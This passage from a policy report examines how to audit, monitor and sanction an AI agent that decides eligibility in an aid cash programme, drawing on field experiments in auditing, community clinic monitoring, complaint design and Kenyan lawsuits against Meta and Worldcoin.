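Each sampled case then needs evidence from outside the agent, such as an identity document, the mobile-money company's withdrawal record or an interview at home. Having a second AI agent review the first one's decisions would be cheaper, but the two may make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent judges. They also calculate that an internal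 team using the provider's logs and a second agent from the same model family would find only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the values in that calculation themselves, so the figure is an illustration rather than a measurement.

The agency should be able to correct factual errors in the draft report, but not to decide whether or when it appears.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If the cash agency changed the agent's model or instructions, the auditor could rerun the test applications within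 a day and repeat the village visits only if the answers differed.

### What developers disclose

An auditor would have less work if developers published their test results, but few do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. For 23 agents, the researchers found no information about outside testing. They could document it for only three, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

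The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence, did not test the agents, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Developers may have run tests that they did not publish, so the figures measure what an outsider can learn, which is what matters to an auditor with no special access.

Much of what developers do publish is about the model, not the agent. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. A model can do well in its developer's tests, yet an agent built on it can still refuse eligible families because the aid agency wrote a confusing instruction or connected it to an outdated database. Staufer and colleagues describe how dividing the work between companies can leave none of them responsible for such failures. HubSpot, for example,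 cannot foresee every use of the tool it sells to businesses for building agents, and those businesses cannot inspect the underlying model.

The Index leaves out agents designed for one purpose, so an aid agency's cash agent would not appear in it, and an auditor would have to test the agent from scratch.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An organisation usually hires its own auditor and can choose a more lenient one the next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit yearly audits since 1996, and they choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution board. Under the existing system, factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a textile factory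 cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

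Under the old arrangement, auditors reported only 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, whereas the engineers found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better firms.

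Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

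Donors could copy much of this. Several ministries could pay into one fund, assign auditors to aid agencies by lottery and send a second team to revisit a fifth of the households. Auditors would then lose nothing by reporting bad news, and the agencies could not replace them.

An independent audit is only as reliable as its evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 on three criteria: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor uses the same AI components as the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the common fund appointed the cash auditor and people did the checking, the first two grades could be high, but an audit that relied on a log the agency can edit would still get only a 1. The agency could improve on this by sending a university a cryptographic fingerprint of each record on the day it creates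 the record. If anyone changed the record later, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal the family's details, as long as the agency mixed a secret random value into each record before fingerprinting it. It would also not show whether the record was true when the agency created it.

### Audits that officials know are coming

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with grants of around $8,800. The central government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project. To measure missing money separately from the audits, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate the materials used, surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned.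 They compared the road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent.

Missing spending on the roads was 19.2 percent in villages that were certain to be audited and 27.7 percent in those that were not. Olken estimates that the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, though one version of the analysis puts the effect at less than five.

The experiment also tested wider participation. In some villages the team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. About 40 percent more people took part, but average missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers cared about their own pay, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. The comment forms did reduce missing spending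 where schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from steering them to their supporters.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the spending remained unexplained. The government's auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Officials' relatives also got more of the project jobs, possibly because the auditors did not look at who was hired.

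The aid agency might adapt in a similar way. If it knows that auditors will count refusals, it could let the agent leave doubtful applications pending. The standard should therefore count an application still pending after its deadline as a refusal. The prospect of an audit can deter only people. The staff who write the agent's instructions and test it might take more care, but the agent itself will not read birth dates more carefully.

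### The state behind both results

The Gujarat reform gave information to a pollution board that could act on it by withdrawing an auditor's licence, closing a factory or having its water and electricity cut off. In the year before the experiment, about 10 percent of the factories had lost a utility connection at least once. The board kept its harshest measures for the worst offenders. Over 70 percent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. This probably explains why the dirtiest factories cleaned up and the others did not.

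The Indonesian result relied on a national audit agency that could enter every village, and on local democracy. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, but the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting, and village heads had to win elections. The audits seem to have worked best where the head faced re-election within two years.

A group of donors could arrange a lottery, a common fund and repeat visits for district B by contract alone, provided the armed group let the auditors in. But the donors could not reproduce the regulator's power to close a factory or the voters' power to remove a village head. The ministry can threaten the agency's next grant, but it has no such power over a commander who adds his relatives to the list. Reading the findings aloud in B could also endanger the people who gave interviews. The reform would therefore probably make reports from B more accurate,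 but improve only the practices the agency itself controls.

### How many cases to check

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2 percent of the 40,000 households, or 800. A household drawn at random has a 98 percent chance of not being one of them, so the chance that a random sample of 149 households includes no errors is 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times, or just under 5 percent. The sample therefore gives the auditor a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the auditor finds none, the true rate is probably below about 2 percent.

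A sample with only about three errors is too small to estimate the error rate well. At 95 percent confidence, the usual formula for the number of cases needed is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected error rate and d is the acceptable margin of error. If p is 0.02 and d is 0.01, the auditor needs about 753 cases. The auditor would expect around 15 errors among them and could report a rate of 2 percent, give or take one percentage point.

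Both figures assume that the auditor picks each household separately, which would mean visiting hundreds of places. Interviewing 20 households in each of 38 villages is much cheaper, but neighbours often suffer the same error, for example because they speak the same dialect. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.05, those 760 interviews give about as much information as 390 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from one point to about 1.4. At $3,000 a village, roughly what aid agencies have paid for a monitoring visit in Afghanistan, the audit would cost $114,000. Revisiting eight villages as a check would add $24,000. An audit of this size once a year would cost about 0.5% of the $28.8 million that the programme pays out.

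An auditor who trusted the agency's list of refusals could find errors with far fewer visits. If the agent had refused 2,000 households, 800 of them wrongly, visiting six of the 2,000 at random would give the auditor a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. But the auditor would miss ignored applications and any refusals that the agency had left off the list. To check whether the list was complete, the auditor could visit a random sample of everyone else as well as some of the listed households.

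An average can hide a group that fares much worse. In Barcelona, men and women had almost identical results overall, but Galdón-Clavell found that women's shortlisting rate for mid-salary jobs was only 79 percent of men's. Suppose a tenth of the cash households speak a minority language, and the agent wrongly refuses 11 percent of them but only 1 percent of the others. The overall rate is still 2 percent. A random sample of 149 would include only about 15 minority-language households, so the auditor should draw extra cases from that group and adjust for them when calculating the overall rate.

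### When one district is closed

Now suppose the armed group keeps the auditor out of district B. In A and C, which have 30,000 households between them, the auditor finds that the agent has wrongly refused 2 percent, or 600. Without independent evidence from B, the number wrongly refused there could be anything from none to all 10,000. The total could then be anywhere from 600 to 10,600 of the 40,000 households, or 1.5 to 26.5 percent.

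That range is correct only if the 2 percent is exact. If it came from 753 independently drawn households, the true rate in A and C could easily be 1 or 3 percent, which would widen the overall range to between 0.75 and 27.25 percent. More interviews in A and C would reduce this extra uncertainty, but they would not show what happened in B.

The 2 percent rate may not hold in B, which may have more shared phones, a different dialect or a commander who interferes with registration. Some places may also escape an audit because people there have something to hide. In the Gujarat experiment, about 30 percent of the factories filed no audit report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old arrangement, these included especially dirty ones.

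Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that a record of unknown coverage should support conclusions only about what was observed. They describe a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. Even if the company had proved that nobody had tampered with those 82 records, they would still have been evidence about only part of each page. Similarly, even flawless interviews in A and C are evidence only about A and C.

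The auditor could therefore report an error rate of about 2 percent in A and C, and say that the programme as a whole has wrongly refused at least several hundred households. The auditor could also publish the full range, and state who prevented the visit to B unless that would put someone in danger. It would be wrong to announce that the whole programme has an error rate of 2 percent, or to claim that B is fine or that it is failing. Partial access can be enough to prove that the agent has a problem, but not that it works well everywhere.

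If the ministry accepted the 2 percent as the result for the whole programme, the agency would benefit from keeping auditors out of its worst district. The ministry could judge the agency by the top of the range instead, but then the agency might leave B altogether, and 10,000 households would lose their money because of a checkpoint the agency does not control. It would be fairer to expect the agency to help narrow the range by other means.

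Some of these methods do not require anyone to enter B. Suppose the mobile-money company's records show that 9,000 of the 10,000 households on the list for B received their payment. Then the agent wrongly refused at most 1,000 households there, and the overall range shrinks to between 1.5 and 4 percent. This holds only if the company kept its records honestly, and it does not cover families who never got onto the list.

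Suppose interviewers then telephone the 1,000 unpaid households and reach 400. If the evidence shows that the agent refused 300 of these correctly and 100 wrongly, the total lies between 700 and 1,300 households, or between 1.75 and 3.25 percent. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 600 households that did not answer, some of which may have lost their phones or fled.

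## Complaints and monitoring by the people affected

An auditor who phones unpaid households learns only about families who are on the list and answer the phone. Families can also report errors themselves, and they are the first to know when the money stops. Whether reporting helps depends on whom they can tell and what that person can do.

### The long route and the short route

*The framework for service provision*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2004 World Development Report on services for poor people, breaks accountability into five parts. Somebody asks for a service, pays for it, receives it, finds out how good it was, and can reward or punish the supplier. A person buying a sandwich does all this within minutes, and can punish the shop for a bad one by not coming back. Public services usually depend on a long route, in which citizens put pressure on politicians and politicians direct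 the clinic or school. On the short route, users deal with the provider directly, by going elsewhere, complaining or monitoring the staff.

The long route works only if politicians fear losing office. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports that winning candidates for sub-county councils in Uganda have beaten their rivals by an average of 52 percentage points. The short route seems to avoid this problem, and a donor can pay for a village meeting without reforming a parliament.

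Aid recipients lack two of the five parts, because they don't pay for the aid and can't punish those who provide it. Finance & Development (2003) explains that customers have power over a business because they can refuse to buy from it again. A family in district B that refuses to deal with the cash agent loses $60 a month, while the aid agency loses nothing.

Users of free AI services are in a similar position. Someone who gets medical advice from a free chatbot can stop using it, but the company loses no fee, and the user may have no doctor to ask instead. The company would hardly notice if a few thousand speakers of a minority language left, though it would notice the loss of millions of users.

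Patients who leave put little pressure on free public clinics either. Among the Ugandan households that Raffler and colleagues surveyed, only 45 percent of those with a health problem had gone to a government health centre, while 32 percent had treated themselves or seen a traditional healer. Staff salaries did not depend on whether these patients came back, so reformers tried to strengthen the other part of the short route, in which users monitor staff and demand better service.

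### Community monitoring of Ugandan clinics

From 2004, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural public clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. They randomly chose 25 for a monitoring programme. Local organisations held one meeting with residents, one with staff and one with both, and presented report cards comparing the clinic with others and with national standards. Residents and staff then agreed on a plan. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* reports that after a year, 97 children under five had died per 1,000 live births around the monitored clinics, about a third fewer than the 144 around the others.

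A later paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017), gives a smaller figure. It puts the fall in deaths in the programme's first year at 26 percent for children under five and 32 percent for infants. More than four years after the programme began, under-five deaths were still 23 percent lower than around the comparison clinics. It describes the follow-up as minimal, although the organisers repeated the meetings in 2007 and 2008.

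The report cards seem to have mattered. In a second experiment with 25 other clinics, organisers held the meetings at 13 of them without report cards, and little changed. Residents who had seen report cards planned to tackle problems the clinic could fix itself, such as absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, while residents who hadn't mostly wanted more money and medicine from higher authorities. This experiment was too small to reliably detect a fall in deaths of less than around 40 percent.

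A decade later, Raffler and colleagues tested a programme modelled closely on the first one. Their study covered 376 health centres, and the main analysis uses surveys of 7,288 households to compare centres that received the complete programme with centres that received nothing (187 in total). About 100 people came to the average community meeting, and organisers returned every six months. Twenty months after the start, residents were not monitoring staff more or using the centres more, and child deaths had not measurably fallen. The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction each rose by less than 0.08 standard deviations, a very small gain. Centres in the programme were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Staff can partly prevent these shortages by ordering on time and not stealing the stock.

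Raffler and colleagues think that initial health conditions explain much of the difference between the two studies. Nationally, about 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five in 2004, but only 59 when the later programme began. Within their own study, deaths did fall around the centres where child mortality had been highest. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where the national rate was 145, also reduced child deaths. More people used the clinics there, but residents did not put more pressure on staff. An Indian trial, where the rate was 78, would be a helpful middle case, but Raffler and colleagues report its results inconsistently. They write in the introduction that it reduced child deaths, but list no significant effect in a later table.

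The first result may have been partly luck, since it came from only 50 clinics and small studies that find large effects often overestimate them. The lasting gains are only limited reassurance because they come from the same clinics. If the communities chosen for monitoring happened to be improving faster from the start, they might well have stayed ahead. The explanation based on starting conditions is also uncertain, since it rests on comparing a handful of countries that differ in many other ways. The later study is a better guide to what community monitoring would achieve in most of Africa today, because it is larger and child mortality there is now closer to the level in that study, though a district at war may have more in common with Uganda in 2004.

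### Trials in Indonesia and Tanzania

The Transparency for Development project ran a related programme for mothers and newborns in two countries. *Can Transparency and Accountability Programs Improve Health?* (Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues, 2019) describes trials with 100 participating and 100 comparison communities in each country. A facilitator gathered about 15 residents, told them about local problems with care and helped them plan what to do. Participants received no money to carry out their plans. The programme had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome in either country, and the trials were large enough to rule out all but small effects.

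At the final meeting, participants said they had completed 58 percent of their planned activities. Interviews suggested that the true figure was 36 percent in Indonesia and 52 percent in Tanzania. A year and a half later, people in only 35 percent of the communities could recall a specific, tangible improvement.

Care was also improving without the programme. The share of births in a health facility rose from 55 to 74 percent across all the Indonesian communities, which might have hidden small gains from the programme. Arkedis and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because other measures improved much less.

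The actions people chose may matter more. In 93.5 percent of communities, they planned to inform or persuade their neighbours, for example about the benefits of giving birth in a clinic. Only 36 percent planned any action to improve staff attitudes, staff effort or trust in staff. By inference, families who learned the cash agent's error rate might help each other write clearer applications but never challenge the agency. Clearer applications would be useful, but without a challenge the agent would keep misreading birth dates.

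### Voice and teeth

In *Social Accountability*, Fox (2015) uses 25 quantitative evaluations to argue that researchers have lumped together two approaches. A tactical approach gives people local information and relies on them to force a change. A strategic approach also makes it safer to speak up, connects people in different places, and strengthens the state's capacity to respond. Fox calls this capacity "teeth" and people's demands "voice", and finds much better results where the two are combined.

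In one experiment in India, poor people applied for ration cards, and officials ignored most of them. Applicants who also filed a request under the right-to-information law, asking what had happened to their application, consistently got their cards. Bribery was the only other method that worked as well. Officials can be fined for ignoring such requests, and they may also have feared for their careers. In Andhra Pradesh, the state government bypassed local politicians to organise public hearings on a rural jobs programme. In Rajasthan, where activists had invented these hearings, local politicians blocked them.

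Fox says that his cases do not amount to proof, and one of them fits his theory poorly. He counts the first Ugandan experiment as a success for citizen voice, although it was local, relied on information and came with no reform of the state. Raffler and colleagues then found almost no effect from nearly the same design. The distinction between strategic and tactical programmes explains little if a programme can count as strategic when it works and tactical when it fails.

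The later Ugandan study still offers some support for the importance of the power to discipline staff, which government health officials had and residents lacked. The gain in treatment quality was nearly twice as large where officials attended the meetings. Residents did not put more pressure on staff in those places, which suggests that the officials' presence influenced staff directly. But the researchers did not assign officials to meetings at random, so those places may have been better run anyway. Power also isn't enough by itself, since the health administrators in Udaipur excused the nurses' absences.

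For the cash agent, the foreign ministry could be the authority with the power to enforce changes. Families' complaints would carry more weight if the ministry received the results directly and the grant agreement set out what the agency had to fix. Community pressure from the families would then supplement the ministry's power over the agency. In district B, the local authority with the power to enforce changes is the commander, whose help could be worse than none.

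### Who complains, and what happens next

Aid organisations commonly offer hotlines, help desks or suggestion boxes. The Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code for aid work, commits them to welcoming and addressing complaints. The CHS Alliance, a network that promotes the code, reported in 2022 that organisations scored lower on this commitment than on any of the other eight.

To complain, people need to know what is being done to them and where to report it. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes a household in Amman where a domestic worker may not know that a camera in the living room sends video to somebody's phone. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but she could not name a form or an authority for making a complaint. A hotline for the cash agent would similarly favour people who have their own phone, speak the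 operator's language and know that they should have been paid. Women who share a husband's phone and people who cannot read the refusal would probably use it less, even if the agent made more mistakes about them.

Fear keeps other people from complaining. Transparency for Development's *Accountability for Health Policy Brief* describes villagers who each gave 1,000 Tanzanian shillings for a wooden box where patients could complain anonymously about rude clinic staff. The box was empty when they first opened it. A clinic employee thought people were afraid to leave comments, but also said the box had pushed staff to work harder. That is one person's impression, but it shows that an empty box could mean that patients are afraid or that staff have improved. A clerk who can strike families off an aid list has more power over them than a rude nurse does, so they may keep quiet about worse treatment.

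Organisations often judge a complaint system by how many cases it closes, which can be very misleading. Suppose the cash agency receives 300 complaints in a month and closes 270, or 90 percent. It might have closed 150 because nobody answered when staff called back, rejected 90 and reversed the agent's decision in 30, in which case only a tenth of those who complained would have got their money back. The Indonesian and Tanzanian trials had a similar gap between the activities people called complete and the improvements anyone could later remember. Closure rates are also hard to compare across organisations, because each can decide what "closed" means.

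Complaint systems are also easy to cut. ICRC's *We Can Adapt to Anything, But Not to War*, based on research in the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and Ukraine, warns that shrinking budgets have encouraged a "back to basics" approach that may neglect listening to communities. An agency that adopts an AI agent to save money may be tempted to close its help desk at the same time, even though families will then need a person to talk to.

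### Appealing against a hidden score

Colombia's Sisbén, which estimates how well off households are, shows how a formal appeal can become much less useful when the criteria are hidden. Earlier versions relied mainly on surveys of visible living conditions, so a family who thought the surveyor had made a mistake could point to a dirt floor, for example. According to Just Security, the current version, Sisbén IV, also uses credit histories, loans, financial activity and telecommunications data.

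Suppose a woman lends her phone to four neighbours, who all buy credit for it, and the system treats the spending as a sign of higher income. She can prove that she is poor, but she can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know that the system counted the phone credit, and the official hearing her appeal may not know either.

The government has a serious reason for secrecy, which is to prevent false claims, and officials as well as applicants might exploit a known formula. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover showed in 2011 that after municipal officials learned the formula for an early version of Sisbén, scores began to cluster just on the eligible side of the cut-off. The clustering was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

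An agency could prevent this without hiding everything. It could keep the exact weights secret, let an independent reviewer examine them, and still show each household the facts on its file. The woman could then see the phone spending and explain it. Some people would use this information to work out what to hide, so the agency should check the facts that are easiest to fake against other evidence. The cash agent needs less secrecy because its criteria are simple categories, such as having an older person in the household. It can publish them all and check birth dates against documents.

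### A complaint channel for the cash agent

The following design applies these lessons to the cash programme. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Part | What the agency would do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell every family about a refusal, a stopped payment or a delay, and say that software was involved | The message reaches a shared or lost phone |
| Reason | Give the fact that decided the case, in the family's language, with a recording for people who can't read | The reason is too vague to correct |
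| Route without a phone | Take complaints at a desk that opens on fixed days, and from a relative or neighbour whom the family chooses | Someone watches who visits the desk |
| Human decision | Have a person outside the programme team review the case, with the power to restore payment | The reviewer copies the agent's answer |
| Deadline | Decide within ten working days, and pay provisionally after that | Staff reject cases in a hurry to meet the deadline |
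| Published results | Report complaints, reversals and delays by district and reason | Small numbers identify a family |

A message saying "Our records say the oldest person in your household was born in 1981" would let the family of the grandmother whose birth year the agent misread spot the mistake, while "you do not meet the criteria" would not. But the more detailed message could be dangerous if soldiers search the family's phone, or embarrassing if other families share it. Staff should therefore ask each family at registration how they want to hear from the agency. Some may prefer a message that only asks them to visit the desk.

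The reviewer will need the family's original messages, which the agency plans to delete after 60 days, so the notice should set a deadline for complaints before then. Anyone who misses the deadline should be able to apply again with new evidence.

All this is affordable. If the agent drops 2,000 households in a month and 300 complain, half-hour reviews would take 150 hours, about one person's full-time work for the month. Even if every review ran late and every family was ineligible, a month of provisional payments would cost $18,000, less than 1 percent of the monthly budget. The desks and the staff to run them would probably cost more than the reviews.

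A complaint about software can also help people who never complain. Unlike a tired clerk who misreads one birth date, an agent that misreads a certain style of handwriting or date format will probably do it again. When a reviewer upholds a complaint, the agency should search its records for similar cases and correct those too. This also protects the person who complained, because a commander who sees forty families back on the list can't easily tell which one spoke up. Whether to compensate the families for the months they went hungry is a separate question.

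The published results need to be compared with an independent audit. Suppose an audit finds that the agent wrongly refused 2 percent of households in both districts A and C, or 400 households in A and 200 in C. If reviewers upheld 120 complaints in A and 10 in C, the complaints channel reached 30 percent of the wronged households in A but only 5 percent in C. Without the audit, C would look better run because reviewers upheld so few complaints there. In B, where the auditors can't go, the agency should not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that the agent is working well.

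### Reprisals and capture

The local partner that registers families is a convenient place to take complaints, but its staff may be the people who demanded a bribe, or sex, for a place on the list. The agency should therefore offer at least one route that the partner doesn't control, such as a women's organisation or a clinic that people visit for other reasons. It should also give each complainant a numbered slip and send the number, without the family's name, to an outside body. If the partner throws a complaint away, the gap in the numbers will show that it is missing.

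Local leaders can easily take over a complaints committee of residents. Fox describes village education committees in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, made up of the head teacher, the head of the village government and three parents chosen by local officials. A quarter of the parents denied being members, and 92 percent of villagers did not know that the committee existed. The agency could choose members by lot from different neighbourhoods and language groups and replace them regularly. This would make the committee harder to fill with allies, though a commander could still threaten the people chosen. A single committee may also fail to represent everyone, since J-PAL notes that the first Ugandan programme worked less well in communities with several ethnic groups or large differences in income. The committee can advise on what counts as a fair decision without seeing individual cases.

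Leaders can exploit complaints as well as suppress them. A headman might encourage dozens of people to report a rival's family as too rich for aid, or coach his own relatives through appeals. The agent might then mistake coordinated false reports for independent ones. The agency should let a complaint restore a payment after review, but require independent evidence before stopping one because of an accusation.

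If the armed group decided to punish people in district B for complaining, none of these precautions would keep them safe. The agency would then do better to close the desk there and stop asking families to come forward. It could still search its own records for errors like those people reported in A and C, and restore payments in B without anyone there having to ask.

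## Stopping, penalising and compensating

Restoring a payment helps one family in district B, but it does not stop the agent from making the same mistake next month. A sanction can have four aims, and few measures achieve all of them. In the cash programme, stopping the harm could mean removing the agent's power to end payments. Punishment would hold someone accountable, such as a manager who relabelled wrongful refusals as connection faults. Deterrence would give this agency and others a reason to take care beforehand. Repair would pay the family the $60 it missed, and perhaps something towards the debts it ran up meanwhile.

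A fine has no effect on software, so anyone who wants to punish or deter has to find a person or organisation with something to lose. Stopping, penalising and compensating can also conflict. If the provider closed the agency's account, the agent would stop at once, but so would every eligibility check in progress. A heavy fine would punish the agency but might leave it too poor to compensate anyone.

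### Who holds which power

| Sanctioner | What it can do | Speed | Evidence it needs | Why it may not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Close the account or restrict the model | Minutes | A suspected breach of its terms | It sees little of the harm and earns too little to investigate |
| Messaging or payment company | Block a sender, or cap or freeze payments | Minutes to days | A suspicious pattern, a complaint or a government order | Wrongful refusals do not show in its records, and it needs its licence |
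| Donor | Withhold money, add conditions or change the agency | Days to months | Whatever the grant agreement requires | Recipients may suffer, and a scandal embarrasses the donor too |
| Host regulator | Suspend the activity, fine, or order deletion of data | Days to suspend, months or years to fine | Signs of a breach of national law | It may lack staff, fear losing investment or be hostile to the victims |
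| Host court | Issue orders and award damages | Months for interim orders, years for a judgment | Proof from whoever sues, and a link to the country | The defendant may be abroad or immune, and judges may face pressure |
| Home-state court | Award damages and seize assets to pay them | Years | Proof, and a legal basis for hearing about harm abroad | Its own law may bar the claim, and victims may not find a lawyer |
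| Industry body | Suspend or expel a member | Months | A breach of its code | Its members fund it, and outsiders can ignore it |

The companies that can act within minutes are the least likely to learn of a wrongful refusal, because they look for other problems. For example, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires customers' data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can study and limit attempts to get round the safeguards.

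With an open-weight model, there is no account to close. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can then intervene only at certain chokepoints. For the cash agent, the obvious chokepoint would be the mobile-money company.

### The Kenyan suits against Meta

Three Kenyan suits against Meta, which owns Facebook, show how long a host state's courts can take even when they accept a case. None concerns an AI agent, but each raises the problem of who is responsible for work that a foreign company has divided among contractors.

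Daniel Motaung reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi, formally employed by an outsourcing company called Sama. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and poor mental-health support, as Nothias describes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre in January 2023, and that March, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its new contractor not to hire them.

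Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it had no registered company in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed. In Motaung's case, the judge gave weight to the advertising money Meta earns in Kenya. In the other case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that Meta lost its appeal in September 2024.

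The interim orders achieved much less than the moderators had hoped. In June 2023 the court told Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mediation collapsed in October. DW reports that the moderators rejected an offer as too low, while their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies were only buying time. In December the judge declined to find Meta in contempt over the moderators' missing pay.

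Neither case has reached a judgment. The labour court postponed rulings it had planned for 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination. The moderators say her affidavit misleadingly denied that Meta had any part in hiring and dismissing them. The two cases now run together, and at that point they were still waiting for a hearing date. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a further suit for about $28 million. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that in November a human-rights organisation, The Oversight Lab, was still demanding compensation and an investigation of the companies.

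The third suit concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region between 2020 and 2022. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. A viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the party that was fighting the government. Three weeks after the first such post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. In December 2022 his son, a former Amnesty International researcher whom such posts had also targeted, sued Meta together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified the hatred. They want the company to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages and to create a $1.6 billion fund for victims.

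Kenya's High Court could hear a case about a murder in Ethiopia because Facebook's moderators worked in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. Sama stopped that work three months later. The court accepted the case in April 2025 and was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. Almost four years after the filing, the judges had still not decided whether Meta did anything wrong. If a family refused by the cash agent had to wait as long, it would miss 47 payments, or $2,820.

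The delay is only partly the courts' fault. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side. Meta also fought over jurisdiction and over how the petitioners could serve papers on it abroad. This suggests that a family in district B would do better to sue the aid agency, which has an office in the capital, than a model provider that has none. Meta also argued that its terms of service require users to sue in the United States. A provider might make the same argument against the aid agency, but could hardly make it against a family that never signed anything.

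A host court can sometimes reach a final order, as one did in Nigeria. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Lagos judge ruled in September 2026 that Meta's contract with its users did not justify profiling them for advertising. The judge gave the company eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 payment is trivial for Meta, so the instruction to change its practice matters more. Nigeria's consumer-protection commission had fined Meta $220 million in 2024, and Meta warned in response that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A government whose country had fewer customers would find such a threat harder to resist.

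### Kenya's action against Worldcoin

Kenya moved much faster against Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. In May 2023 the data protection commissioner told the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, to stop collecting the scans. The company launched the project publicly in July anyway, and crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50. On 2 August the interior ministry suspended the project.

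The ministry could enforce this because the scanners needed staff, premises and a queue. An AI agent that works by text message needs none of these in the country, so the ministry would have to go through the phone company, the payment company or the deployer's office.

Kenya stopped Worldcoin's scanning in days but took another 21 months to order a partial remedy. The company had scanned about 350,000 Kenyans by the time of the suspension. In May 2025 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, that the company had neither obtained valid consent nor properly assessed the risks to privacy. It ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision, but awarded no money to the people scanned.

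A government with this power can also use it against its own people. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that African states are both essential for correcting AI harms and a source of them. They point out that Kenya's government ordered an internet shutdown during protests over a tax bill in 2024. Such a shutdown would also have stopped any aid agent that needed the network.

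### Courts at home, and defendants nobody can sue

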